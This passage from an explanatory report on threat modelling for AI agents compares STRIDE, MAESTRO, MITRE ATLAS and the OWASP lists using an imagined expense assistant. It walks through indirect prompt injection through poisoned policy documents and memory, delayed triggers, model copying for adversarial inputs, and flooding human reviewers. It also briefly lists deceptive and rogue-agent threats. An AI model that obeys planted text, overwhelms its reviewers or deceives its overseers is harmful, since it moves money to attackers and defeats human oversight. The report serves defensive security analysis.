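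Weeks later, an employee who has already paid for the conference uploads a genuine receipt. The expense application retrieves the price list because it is relevant to the claim. The LLM treats the sentence as company policy. It then requests a payment to the account in the price list instead of a refund to the employee. The payment tool sends the order to the bank, and the money goes to the attacker.

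An analyst using STRIDE per element could record every part of this attack:

| What happens | MAESTRO layer | STRIDE record |
|---|---|---|
| A false rule enters the policy documents | 2 | Tampering with a data store |
| The LLM follows the rule and requests the wrong payment | 1 and 3 | Elevation of privilege through the LLM |
| The payment tool and bank pay an outsider | 3 and 7 | Elevation of privilege through the payment tool |
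| The log lacks the passage that led to the payment | 5 | Repudiation |

The procedure has no step for connecting these four separate records, so the team may misjudge how serious each one is. An analyst thinking only about the policy documents may imagine an employee raising the meal allowance and rate the tampering as a minor risk. They may also check who could edit the documents without permission and find nobody, because the finance staff who added the price list were allowed to.

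With MAESTRO, the team is supposed to look for this connection in step 3. It would record one threat that starts in layer 2 and ends in layer 7, and rate it by the money lost. From this combined record, the team could also see that filtering receipts would not help, because the employee's receipt is genuine. Finance staff could keep outside documents apart from company rules, and the payment tool could still refuse any account that doesn't belong to the employee.

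However, the layers do not show the analyst which path to follow. Seven layers make 21 pairs and 210 sequences of three different layers, and Huang does not say how to choose among them. A data flow diagram is more helpful because its arrows run from the policy documents through the application, the LLM and the payment tool to the bank. An attack tree with "the company pays an outsider" at the root would also lead to the price list, provided the analyst counts policy documents among the sources of text that reach the LLM. MAESTRO's advantage over STRIDE per element is its dedicated step for finding such paths, so it offers less to a team that already draws attack trees.

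The playbook narrows the search with seven common patterns. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Cross-Layer Scenarios* describes one in which a user logs in with limited rights, but the agent acts through a service account with wider rights. Other systems trust that account, so the user can get the agent to do things the user isn't authorized to do. The expense assistant has the same weakness. The analyst had to work it out under elevation of privilege, whereas the pattern describes it directly.

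Advice for simpler systems could make the false price list easier to miss. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* recommends concentrating on layers 1, 3, 4 and 6 when looking for threats, but the price list enters through layer 2. The analyst would have to catch it later, when reviewing the patterns that involve retrieval.

### The playbook's own expense agent

Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies* includes an agent almost identical to the expense assistant, except that people review its decisions. Some of the threats listed for this agent are ordinary security problems that STRIDE covers, such as credentials left in a code repository or an attacker who deletes selected log entries. Others would be useful additions to the analysis of the expense assistant.

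One is that the LLM may flag a receipt on one occasion and approve it on another, so an employee could keep resubmitting a doubtful claim until it passes. The payment tool's rule against paying twice for a claim would not prevent this, because the earlier attempts led to no payment. The application would need to recognise a repeated receipt and return the earlier decision.

An employee could also exploit the way the software retrieves policy. It looks for passages whose meaning resembles the claim, so the employee can choose words that bring up a more generous rule. Calling a dinner "client entertainment" might retrieve a higher limit than calling it a meal. A filter for hidden instructions would find none in the text. This is closer to an ordinary false claim, but the employee can experiment with the wording to see what gets approved.

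The case study also describes an agent that collects information and then approves the claim without validating it. In the expense assistant, ordinary code could prevent this by blocking each payment request until the required checks are complete.

The project considers a different chain the most dangerous, in which the LLM invents a rule, the retrieval software finds text that appears to support it, and the agent then approves a claim based on that rule. This could happen where the LLM writes its own search queries. It doesn't fit the expense assistant as designed, because the application retrieves the policy passages before the LLM receives the claim. A team that copied the chain from the playbook without checking it against its own system diagram would be preparing for a failure that doesn't fit its system.

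Agentic Threat Modeling concludes from the case studies that analysing one layer at a time misses the most dangerous attack chains. It describes the case studies as plausible scenarios, not real incidents. Nobody gave the same systems to a second group using STRIDE, so the examples illustrate cross-layer attacks but don't show how often analysts miss them.

### A test on a network-monitoring agent

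In *Securing Agentic AI* (August 2025), Zambare, Thanikella and Liu of Texas Tech University go further by attacking a working system. They built an agent that captures network traffic, uses an LLM to interpret it and reports suspicious activity on a dashboard. They assigned ten threats to MAESTRO's layers and scored each by multiplying its likelihood, impact and exploitability, all rated from 1 to 3. Resource exhaustion received the maximum score of 27.

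They then tested two of the ten. For resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The time between dashboard updates grew from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13. For knowledge poisoning, they added 20 false reports of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent responded by capturing traffic for longer, which produced a very large file and slowed its detection of real problems.

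The poisoning test is a good example of a cross-layer threat, because false data in one part of the agent used up computing power in another. It also shows that someone who can write to an agent's history can change its behaviour without touching its code. But the researchers edited the history file by hand, so the test does not show whether an attacker could have reached it. They rated the threat's exploitability as low before the test but called the attack "low-effort" afterwards.

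Zambare and colleagues say their results verify that MAESTRO is viable for mapping threats in practice. The tests show that the agent had two weaknesses, but not that the team needed MAESTRO to find them. The team did not analyse the agent with STRIDE, and the attacks are clear cases of denial of service and tampering, which are both STRIDE categories. The agent ran on a single machine, so the tests also provide little evidence about groups of agents, MAESTRO's main subject. The team proposed defences for every layer but did not repeat the attacks with them in place.

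Two of the paper's tables assign a primary layer to each of the same ten threats, but they differ on four. One table puts memory manipulation in layer 1 and compromised suppliers in layer 6, while the other puts them in layers 3 and 2. Since even one team classified the same threats inconsistently, a company should be careful about using layers to decide which department has to fix a problem.

Some practitioners put less weight on the layer labels. Schneider looks for threats by following how attacks enter and spread through an agent, then uses MAESTRO's layers to check that he has covered every component. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a program that scans source code for threats. For each finding, it traces which layer the behaviour starts in and how it spreads. Both uses would still work if people disagreed about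 whether memory belongs in layer 1 or layer 3.

### Adding time to the layers

Narajala and Narayan's 2025 framework, ATFAA, groups nine threats to AI agents into five domains, including attacks on an agent's reasoning, threats that persist over time and ways of getting round oversight. These domains mostly describe what goes wrong, so ATFAA is closer to a list of threat categories than to MAESTRO's inventory of components. Its companion, SHIELD, is a set of defences.

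Kexin Chu proposed the Layered Attack Surface Model in April 2026 in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Like MAESTRO, it has seven layers, but it divides them differently, into foundation, cognitive, memory, tool execution, coordination, ecosystem and governance. Chu also classifies each attack by how long it takes to cause harm after it is planted.

| Class | When the harm occurs | Example in the expense assistant |
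|---|---|---|
| T1 | During the same call to the LLM | A receipt triggers a payment at once |
| T2 | Later in the same session | None, because the assistant handles each receipt separately |
| T3 | In a later session | A false price list causes a payment weeks after someone adds it |
| T4 | After a trigger hidden in the model's training, or through gradual drift with no single cause | A poisoned LLM approves any receipt from a certain hotel |

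Chu illustrates T3 with an imaginary customer-support agent. A PDF receipt contains an instruction, in tiny text, to remember that a certain customer's refunds above $500 should be approved without checks. Six weeks later, the agent finds this "memory" while handling another request and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The log of the first session shows a routine support request and the log of the second shows a routine refund, so neither contains the whole attack.

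Recording the text behind each of the expense assistant's payments would reveal the false price list, but not how it got there. If the company deletes its records after 30 days, the delay may leave it with no evidence of who added the document by the time the payment looks suspicious. It should keep a history of changes to the policy documents for at least as long as they remain in use. Neither STRIDE nor MAESTRO has a specific prompt for this.

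Chu also argues formally that defences don't transfer between layers. Each layer *i* has its own representation *R*ᵢ, the form in which attacks on that layer appear, such as learned weights in the foundation layer or structured tool replies in the tool layer. If a defence reads only *R*ᵢ and an attacker places malicious content only in *R*ⱼ, which shares nothing with *R*ᵢ (*R*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ = ∅), the defence receives the same input with or without the attack. It therefore cannot make detection more likely.

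The weak point in Chu's argument is the assumption that content placed in one layer leaves no trace in another. The false price list is in the policy documents, but it results in a payment request with an unregistered account number, which the payment tool can reject even if nobody has noticed the document. The argument is a good reason not to expect a filter on receipts to catch a poisoned model, but it does not mean that the company needs a separate defence at every layer to stop an attack that has to pass through the payment tool.

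Chu used the model to look for gaps in research, placing 116 papers on a grid of seven layers and four time classes. Many papers belonged in more than one cell, so there were 144 placements. The six cells that combine the coordination, ecosystem and governance layers with time classes T3 or T4 make up 21% of the grid but held only nine placements, or 6.3%. Chu classified all the papers alone, so individual counts could be wrong, and the number of papers doesn't measure how common these attacks are.

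The survey found no benchmark that tests for T3 or T4 attacks. A team that wants to test its assistant against a delayed attack therefore has to design its own test, perhaps by adding a false document to a copy of the system and submitting honest claims over the following weeks. Its report should also write out the names of threats, because "T3 at L3" means an attack on memory that takes effect in a later session in Chu's model, but a misuse of privileges in the agent framework in the MAESTRO playbook.

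## What do AI threat catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists contribute?

The MAESTRO playbook takes its first 15 threats from an OWASP list, and PASTA's fourth stage relies on lists of known attacks. Such catalogues name threats or attack techniques, often with examples and defences, but don't provide a method for examining a particular system. An analyst with only a catalogue has to work out which parts of the diagram to check and what to check them for, both of which STRIDE per element specifies.

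Catalogues are still useful as reminders, much like the ready-made questions that led to the replayed sales data in the Fabrikam example.

### Deciding which entries apply

Catalogues mostly help a team answer "What can go wrong?" The team has to answer "What are we working on?" itself, because a catalogue lists the same threats whatever the team is building. Many entries also suggest defences, and some catalogues come with tests that help answer "Did we do a good job?"

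Deciding which entries apply takes judgement. For example, OWASP's list of agent threats includes memory poisoning, which is relevant to the expense assistant's policy documents even though they aren't usually called a memory. The false price list worked in much the same way, since an attacker got text into a store that the LLM read weeks later. An analyst might miss this and cross the entry out because the assistant has no memory of earlier claims.

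The same list includes overwhelming the people who check an agent's work. An attacker sends so many harmless requests that the reviewers stop reading carefully, then adds a harmful one. This threat doesn't apply to the expense assistant while nobody reviews its payments, but it would if the company asked finance staff to approve each payment. A team should therefore go back to the catalogue after choosing its defences.

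*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, by the security training company CyberDefenders, suggests going through ATLAS one attacker goal at a time and considering what the system's exposure makes possible. For example, attackers may be able to copy a model through a public interface, or poison one that is retrained on users' submissions. The advice is sensible, but the analyst needs a diagram to know what the system exposes.

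### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is a public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE, which also maintains ATT&CK, built it with Microsoft and other contributors. It began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Its main parts are tactics (an attacker's goals at different stages), techniques (ways of achieving those goals), mitigations, and case studies that break attacks down into techniques.

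| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |

The 2021 figures come from the launch notes of MITRE ATLAS (2021), the September 2025 figures from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the November figures from the security vendor Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the May 2026 figures from CyberDefenders. Published totals can differ for the same release. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 170 techniques, apparently because it includes sub-techniques.

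Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns LLMs and agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a MITRE project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK. MITRE describes the two catalogues as complementary. The overlap makes sense because an attacker often reaches an AI system through an ordinary intrusion, such as logging in with a stolen password. The two tactics specific to ATLAS are AI Model Access, which covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model.

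The division between the catalogues is becoming less clear. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for October describes a new version, v20, with techniques aimed at AI. According to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), these include prompt injection and stealing data through AI agents. A team can now look up an attack such as a hidden instruction on a receipt in either catalogue.

MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS also now classify ways of avoiding detection differently. ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic, which covered these methods, in April 2026. According to CyberDefenders' list, the May 2026 release of ATLAS still had the undivided tactic.

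### Microsoft's attack on its own model

CyberDefenders describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company's systems to test them, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. Without changing the code, the team got the model to approve resources it should have refused. The table matches each step to ATLAS and to the nearest STRIDE threat.

| Step | ATLAS tactic or technique | Nearest STRIDE threat |
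|---|---|---|
| Send the model many queries | AI Model Access | None, since each query is ordinary use |
| Train a working copy from the answers | Create Proxy ML Model | Information disclosure |
| Find inputs that the copy handles wrongly | Craft Adversarial Data | None, since this happens outside Microsoft's system |
| Send those inputs to the real model | Impact | Elevation of privilege |

An attacker can make the copied model more realistic by first reading the target company's published research. According to the technique descriptions in the ATLAS data hosted by CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre, companies often use publicly known model designs and train them further on their own data.

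An analyst using STRIDE could record both the copying and the wrongful approval, but the procedure would not connect them. The attacker does the work in between on their own computers, which Hernan and colleagues advise against modelling in detail. The case study shows that copying a model can be both theft and preparation for another attack.

This changes the analysis of the expense assistant, where model theft seemed to be the provider's problem. If the provider sells access to the same LLM to anyone, a dishonest employee can open an account, paste in the expense policy and try forged receipts at home until one passes, without copying the model. When the employee then submits that receipt, the company's log would show only a single successful claim.

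A leak of the standing instructions also becomes more serious, because it would make the employee's practice version more accurate. Keeping the instructions secret would make practising harder, but an employee could still learn a lot without them. The fixed ceiling in the payment tool would limit the loss either way.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP published the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in November 2024. Its entries run from LLM01, prompt injection, to LLM10, unbounded consumption. They mostly describe weaknesses in an application, whereas ATLAS describes an attacker's actions. For example, LLM06, excessive agency, means giving an LLM more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires.

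Some OWASP entries overlap. Shostack points out that LLM02, sensitive information disclosure, and LLM07, system prompt leakage, are both cases of information disclosure in STRIDE. A receipt that makes the expense assistant repeat its system prompt could go under either. Separate entries can still help when the defences differ. A company can keep passwords out of the system prompt and assume that the rest will leak, but it can't accept a leak of employees' medical receipts.

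In the earlier STRIDE analysis, thousands of uploads used up the company's quota. Unbounded consumption also includes the case where the company pays for each use and has no quota, so the service keeps working while the bill grows. An analyst looking only for an outage could miss this. Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Agentic AI Threat Landscape* (2026) mentions unexpected bills of more than $10,000 from this kind of abuse.

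In February 2025, OWASP followed the Top 10 with a list of 15 threats to agents, numbered T1 to T15. The middle column below shows the matching Top 10 entries, as mapped by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The last column gives the STRIDE category that fits best.

| Agent threat | Related Top 10 entry | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | LLM04 Data poisoning | Tampering |
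| T2 Tool misuse | LLM06 Excessive agency | Elevation of privilege |
| T3 Privilege compromise | LLM06 Excessive agency | Elevation of privilege |
| T4 Resource overload | LLM10 Unbounded consumption | Denial of service |
| T5 Cascading hallucinations | LLM09 Misinformation | None |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | LLM01 Prompt injection | Tampering |
| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | LLM09 Misinformation | None |
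| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | None | Repudiation |
| T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | None | Spoofing |
| T10 Overwhelming human reviewers | None | Denial of service, loosely |
| T11 Unexpected code execution | LLM05 Improper output handling | Elevation of privilege |
| T12 Poisoned communication between agents | LLM04 Data poisoning | Tampering |
| T13 Rogue agents | LLM06 Excessive agency | Tampering, if an attacker corrupted the agent |
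| T14 Human attacks on groups of agents | LLM06 Excessive agency | Elevation of privilege |
| T15 Agents manipulating people | LLM09 Misinformation | None |

Tech Jacks Solutions calls 11 of the 15 threats entirely new to agents, with no direct equivalent in earlier LLM security. The consultancy notes that this classification is its own, not OWASP's. Its table weakens the claim, because it gives related Top 10 entries for nine of the 11. The other two are T10 and T8, which is repudiation, a threat Kohnfelder and Garg listed in 1999.

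Ten of the 15 threats fit a STRIDE category fairly easily, and two more fit only partly. The remaining three, which concern false output, misaligned behaviour and agents that manipulate people, do not fit any. PHANTOM-B also has no prompt for deliberate deception by an agent.

OWASP has also begun to turn its catalogue into a method. Its *Securing Agentic Applications Guide* of July 2025 divides an agent into six kinds of component and pairs each with some of the 15 threats, much as Microsoft pairs diagram elements with STRIDE's threat categories. Tech Jacks Solutions reproduces the pairings. The analyst would check the payment tool for tool misuse, privilege compromise, goal manipulation, misaligned behaviour, repudiation and unexpected code execution.

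The pairings need the same caution as Microsoft's table. For the LLM itself, they list only cascading hallucinations, goal manipulation, misaligned behaviour and manipulation of people. An analyst would not be led by any of these to consider a hidden trigger in the provider's training data. Data poisoning is in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, so the analyst needs that list as well. OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, so a team building an agent has three overlapping lists to choose from.

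### Catalogues for different readers

Some catalogues are much less useful than others to a company that only calls someone else's LLM. Shostack compares several with PHANTOM-B. The table below uses his descriptions of each catalogue's readers and his ratings of its detail, except in the row for NIST's taxonomy, which he doesn't rate.

| Catalogue | Main readers | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Berryville Institute's architectural risk analysis for LLMs | People who train LLMs | High |
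| Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | LLM engineers | High |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Developers | High |
| MITRE ATLAS | Organisations that use LLMs | High |
| NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Definitions, a classification of attacks and an index |

Shostack gives no criteria for these ratings and has his own method to promote, but his distinction between readers is still useful. The company with the expense assistant, for example, would get more from OWASP's Top 10 than from Berryville's analysis, because its developers control what the LLM can access and what happens to its output.

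NIST's taxonomy defines attacks and classifies them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The final version (NIST, 2025) covers three kinds of attack on predictive AI: evasion (inputs designed to make a model produce wrong outputs), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative AI, it adds misuse.

Slides by Vassilev, the taxonomy's first author, list three attacker goals, which are disrupting access to a model, making its output incorrect and learning private information. These closely match STRIDE's denial of service, tampering and information disclosure. STRIDE has no equivalent for the attacker's knowledge, but that knowledge made a difference in Microsoft's exercise. An attacker who has the model's weights can start testing inputs immediately, while one who can only send queries has to build a copy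 of the model first.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. NIST is accepting public comments until 18 December.

### Evidence, names and tests

Unlike a letter in a mnemonic, a catalogue can provide evidence that a threat has occurred in practice. A manager who doubts that an invented expense rule matters could look at the Air Canada case in Tech Jacks Solutions' list of incidents. The airline was held liable after its chatbot described a bereavement fare policy that didn't exist.

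The evidence in these catalogues varies in strength. ATLAS's case studies, which CyberDefenders describes as real attacks on real systems, include exercises such as Microsoft's, in which the attackers worked for the target. Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A team with little time could start with the techniques that have stronger evidence. The number of case studies isn't a reliable measure of how common an attack is, because many companies never publish the attacks they suffer.

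ATLAS also gives techniques permanent codes, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection, with separate suffixes for the direct and indirect kinds. A tester can put the code in a report, and a developer elsewhere can look up what it means. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, says that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook risks or reduce security to a box-ticking exercise. Thoughtworks presents this as its own experience and gives no figures. Teams could also treat ATLAS itself as a box-ticking exercise.

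Common names also make it possible to count how often techniques are used. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes how Anthropic matched the activity of 832 accounts it had banned to techniques in ATT&CK. The account holders were using AI to attack others, not attacking AI systems. Anthropic found that 560 of the accounts had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while 54 had used it to move through a network they had already entered.

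The exercise also showed that counting an attacker's techniques is a poor way to judge how dangerous they are. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques each and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK did not fully capture what made these attackers dangerous, partly because AI can now link many steps of an attack together.

A catalogue can also lead directly to a test. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against a corporate chatbot, and let a team choose which model to attack. In May 2026, MITRE still planned to release the code publicly. With similar scripts, the company could send hostile receipts to a copy of the expense assistant after every change to the LLM. A mnemonic doesn't include test material, so someone has to write the receipts first.

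### Length and ageing

Checking each of ATLAS's roughly 101 techniques against the ten elements of the expense assistant would take about 1,000 checks, even without sub-techniques or data flows. STRIDE needs 63 checks with the data flows included. No analyst would check every ATLAS combination, but they would need a reason for each one they skipped, and a newcomer may not know enough to decide which to skip.

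Shorter lists have the opposite problem of being too general. OWASP listed rogue agents 17 months before the Hugging Face incident, but that entry alone wouldn't lead anyone to check whether agents could leave messages in a service that supplies software packages. The analyst needs to combine the general warning with a diagram of the test environment.

Catalogues built on observed attacks also lag behind attackers. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this for ordinary computer systems. PR3TACK, by Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian, lists plausible techniques that nobody has yet seen in a real attack and ranks them by whether they are supported by working code, a technical argument or only early research. ATLAS already reduces the lag by accepting techniques from research, though this makes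 its list longer.

MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so comparisons with other frameworks go out of date quickly. In March 2026, the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that ATLAS had no agent-specific sub-techniques apart from variants of prompt injection, although MITRE had announced new material on agents in September 2025. The consultancy's table of MAESTRO layers also differs from Huang's, putting tools in layer 4, where Huang has deployment and infrastructure.

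Even basic terms change between editions. NIST's draft uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where its 2025 edition used "AI". A company searching its old threat models for the new terms could miss relevant records.

CyberDefenders recommends citing a particular ATLAS release instead of a fixed number of techniques. The company should cite the release in its threat model for the expense assistant and record why it left entries out. At the next review, the analyst could then start with the entries MITRE has added or revised, and reconsider the old ones only where the system has changed.

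## Do AI-specific frameworks find threats that STRIDE misses?

For at least one AI system, a STRIDE analysis missed some of the threats on a list made with MAESTRO. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 48 threats to a Google payment protocol for AI agents, then applied STRIDE to the same protocol with an automated tool, which missed 16 of them. But people compiled the catalogue while software did the STRIDE analysis, so the gap may have little to do with the two methods.

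### A payment protocol for agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an AI agent shop and pay on a user's behalf. Before any money moves, the user signs two digital mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. If the user is absent, the agent signs them within limits the user approved earlier. Both mandates contain a code calculated from the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different purchase.

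These signatures protect a mandate only once it exists, so they don't protect the product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents that the shopping agent reads while preparing it. In one attack that Aviv and colleagues demonstrate, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The shopping agent has a helper that compares each proposed mandate with the user's request, but an update to the helper's instructions lets it accept differences that the surrounding text seems to justify. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need approval for up to $80. The helper raises no warning, the user approves the higher limit as a routine allowance, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera with every signature valid.

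The proposed defences include a fixed rule outside the LLM that lets the system read a price from a merchant's text but not raise the user's limit because of that text.

To build the catalogue, Aviv and colleagues divided a transaction into five phases and described five ways of deploying the protocol. The simplest has one agent on each side, and another has a tool server that buyer and seller share. They then used MAESTRO's seven layers to look for threats and grouped them into five families by what the attacker corrupts.

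### What the STRIDE tool found

STRIDE-GPT uses an LLM to apply STRIDE to a written description of a system. Aviv and colleagues ran it once for each of the five deployments, using OpenAI's gpt-5.3. The descriptions covered the protocol's roles, phases and security properties, but left out MAESTRO's vocabulary and everything in the catalogue. The five runs produced 124 threats in total.

A second LLM, gpt-5.5, then compared each catalogue threat with all 124. A full match had to cover the affected part, what goes wrong, the effect on security and any relevant deployment features. A partial match covered the central failure and its effect but missed some detail specific to AP2.

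| Family | What goes wrong | Full match | Partial match | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | A valid mandate does not reflect what the user wanted | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing | The protocol credits a mandate or receipt to the wrong party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | An agent relies on software, a model or a directory that it should not trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
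| State binding | A payment goes ahead although its conditions have changed or expired | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability | The records do not show who was really responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT found 40% of the threats in the catalogue in full, or 67% including partial matches. The higher figure is probably more relevant to a team at the design stage, because someone can fill in the missing detail once a threat is on the list.

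Two outside annotators with security experience reviewed whether each of the 16 threats that STRIDE-GPT missed was a real threat to AP2 and whether it repeated one that STRIDE-GPT had found. They initially agreed on 15, then resolved the other and accepted all 16 as distinct. All 124 STRIDE threats matched something in the catalogue, so STRIDE-GPT added nothing to it.

The number of misses doesn't measure how serious they are. Only eight of the 48 threats scored "high" for risk in any deployment, so at least half of the 16 misses never scored that high. The paper breaks the misses down by family but doesn't name the individual threats.

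Many of the 48 threats also have little to do with AI, such as stolen signing keys, tampered software builds and old signatures whose cryptography is no longer secure. By Aviv and colleagues' labels, only two of the eight high-risk threats depend on how an LLM behaves. One of the other six relies on a web address with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. A missed threat could therefore result from a gap in an ordinary security analysis rather than from STRIDE failing on AI.

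### Why did accountability fare worst?

STRIDE-GPT missed four of the seven accountability threats, which is surprising because STRIDE's repudiation category seems to cover the same kind of threat. It missed only one of the nine threats in authority spoofing, the family closest to STRIDE's spoofing category.

Repudiation concerns missing evidence, but in several of the accountability threats, the evidence is intact and identifies the wrong party. For example, a shopper may buy from an online marketplace without knowing that another seller sets the terms and supplies the goods. The signed records list only the marketplace. An analyst who checks whether the marketplace could deny the sale will correctly conclude that it can't, and may never ask about the hidden seller.

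Other entries in this family describe missing safeguards, such as an audit trail for each decision or enough monitoring to tell a compromised agent from a normal one. STRIDE-GPT may be less likely to list these because it writes threat scenarios. Another entry concerns a legal duty to delete records that a company later needs for a dispute. In the expense assistant's case, if a former employee asks the company to erase their receipts, the company may also erase the text that explains a suspicious payment. STRIDE's repudiation check would prompt an analyst to protect the log from attackers, but not to consider what the company must delete.

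The family includes a theft in which a small merchant on a shared payments platform collects transaction references and uses them to obtain payment credentials belonging to a rival's customers. An analyst using STRIDE would record this as information disclosure. Aviv and colleagues put it under accountability because the platform's signed records can't show which merchant was behind the request. The four misses are therefore not necessarily failures to find repudiation.

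A lack of research may also have contributed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes governance and accountability threats as severely under-studied, and classes only 16 of its 116 papers under governance and alignment. An LLM trained on published text might therefore have had fewer examples to draw on. This is a guess, and the large amount of older writing about audit logs counts against it.

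This result could also be due to chance. If the 16 misses had fallen at random among the 48 threats, four or more would have landed in this family about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five families would have unusually many misses is higher still.

### People against software

Aviv and colleagues considered using the MAESTRO Analyzer, a program that automates MAESTRO, but rejected it because it uses the same framework as their catalogue. That makes sense if the aim is to check the catalogue against an independent method, but comparing STRIDE with MAESTRO requires running the Analyzer. If it had also found only two thirds of the catalogue, automation would be the likely cause of the gap. If it had found nearly everything, the case for crediting MAESTRO would be stronger.

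They also looked for other AI-specific methods to test, but found no public materials for reproducing an analysis with ASTRIDE or Cyrille and Schwarz's STRIDE-AI, and Narajala and Narayan's ATFAA had no automated procedure.

More work went into the MAESTRO analysis than into the STRIDE-GPT one. Besides working through MAESTRO's layers, Aviv and colleagues defined four kinds of attacker, 11 attack surfaces and 18 things that an attacker might be able to do or know. An analyst using STRIDE could make the same preparations, and might then find many of the same threats. The descriptions given to STRIDE-GPT included some of this work, which Aviv and colleagues acknowledge may have made the two lists more similar. But STRIDE-GPT was run only once on each deployment.

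The study also did not measure how much STRIDE-GPT's results vary between runs on the same deployment. Four of the five runs produced exactly 24 threats, even though the deployments differed considerably. This suggests that the tool tends to produce a list of a certain length rather than list every threat it can find. More runs or a stronger model might have found some of the missing 16.

The researchers reviewed all 32 matches the LLM judge proposed, but not its decisions that a threat had no match. The outside annotators did not check those decisions either, because they compared the 16 threats with the rest of the catalogue, not with STRIDE-GPT's output. Any matches the judge missed would therefore have gone unnoticed and made STRIDE-GPT look worse than it was.

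Finally, the catalogue is both one of the threat lists being compared and the standard for scoring them. STRIDE-GPT could be penalised for missing any threat in the catalogue, but the catalogue could be penalised only if STRIDE-GPT found a threat it lacked. A threat missing from both would not count against either. The comparison is good evidence that careful human work found threats that five automated runs did not, but weak evidence that MAESTRO was the reason.

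### How many threats do people miss with STRIDE?

Even a fair comparison would be hard to interpret without knowing how much analysts normally miss. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured this with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students worked in teams, over three successive years of a course, to analyse an online publishing system for newspapers that had no AI in it.

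Each team applied STRIDE per element with Microsoft's published threat trees, which list concrete examples under each category. The researchers identified which tree entries applied to the system, then counted how many of them each team had found. A team needed to give only one example of each entry, rather than repeat it for every data flow.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
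| System | No security controls | Had controls on logins and access |
| Average diagram size | 14.3 elements | 47.25 elements |
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Applicable threats that teams found | 36% | 31% |
| Average time per team | 25.1 hours | 73.75 hours |
| Correct threats per hour, excluding the write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The hours are the total for all members of a team. In the first two years, the average student team found 21 correct threats, reported about five incorrect ones, and missed 39, about two thirds of those it should have found.

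The students missed those threats even though STRIDE has a category for each of them and the students had the full list in front of them. So a STRIDE analysis that misses a third of the threats to an AI system doesn't by itself show that STRIDE is unsuited to AI. Scandariato et al. and Aviv et al. used different answer keys, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

The result also raises doubt about whether adding a list of AI attacks would fix STRIDE, because these students had a list of reminders and still overlooked most of it. They did worst on denial of service, where they overlooked almost three times as many threats as they found. The trees for that category had 20 entries, including entries in other trees that those trees referred to. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and their impression was that the number of threats overwhelmed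 the teams. MAESTRO's 50 entries and ATLAS's roughly 101 techniques could have the same effect.

Repudiation was the only category in which the students reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, often because their scenarios were vague or unrealistic. Scandariato and colleagues suspect that the students did not really understand the category. If people find repudiation hard to apply, it may be a poor guide to accountability in any system.

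One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, though it also reported 15 incorrect ones. Another found eight of 60. Teams that spent longer did not find more correct threats. With this much variation between teams, giving STRIDE to one team and MAESTRO to another would reveal little about either method, because the better team could find more threats with either.

#### What the students gained

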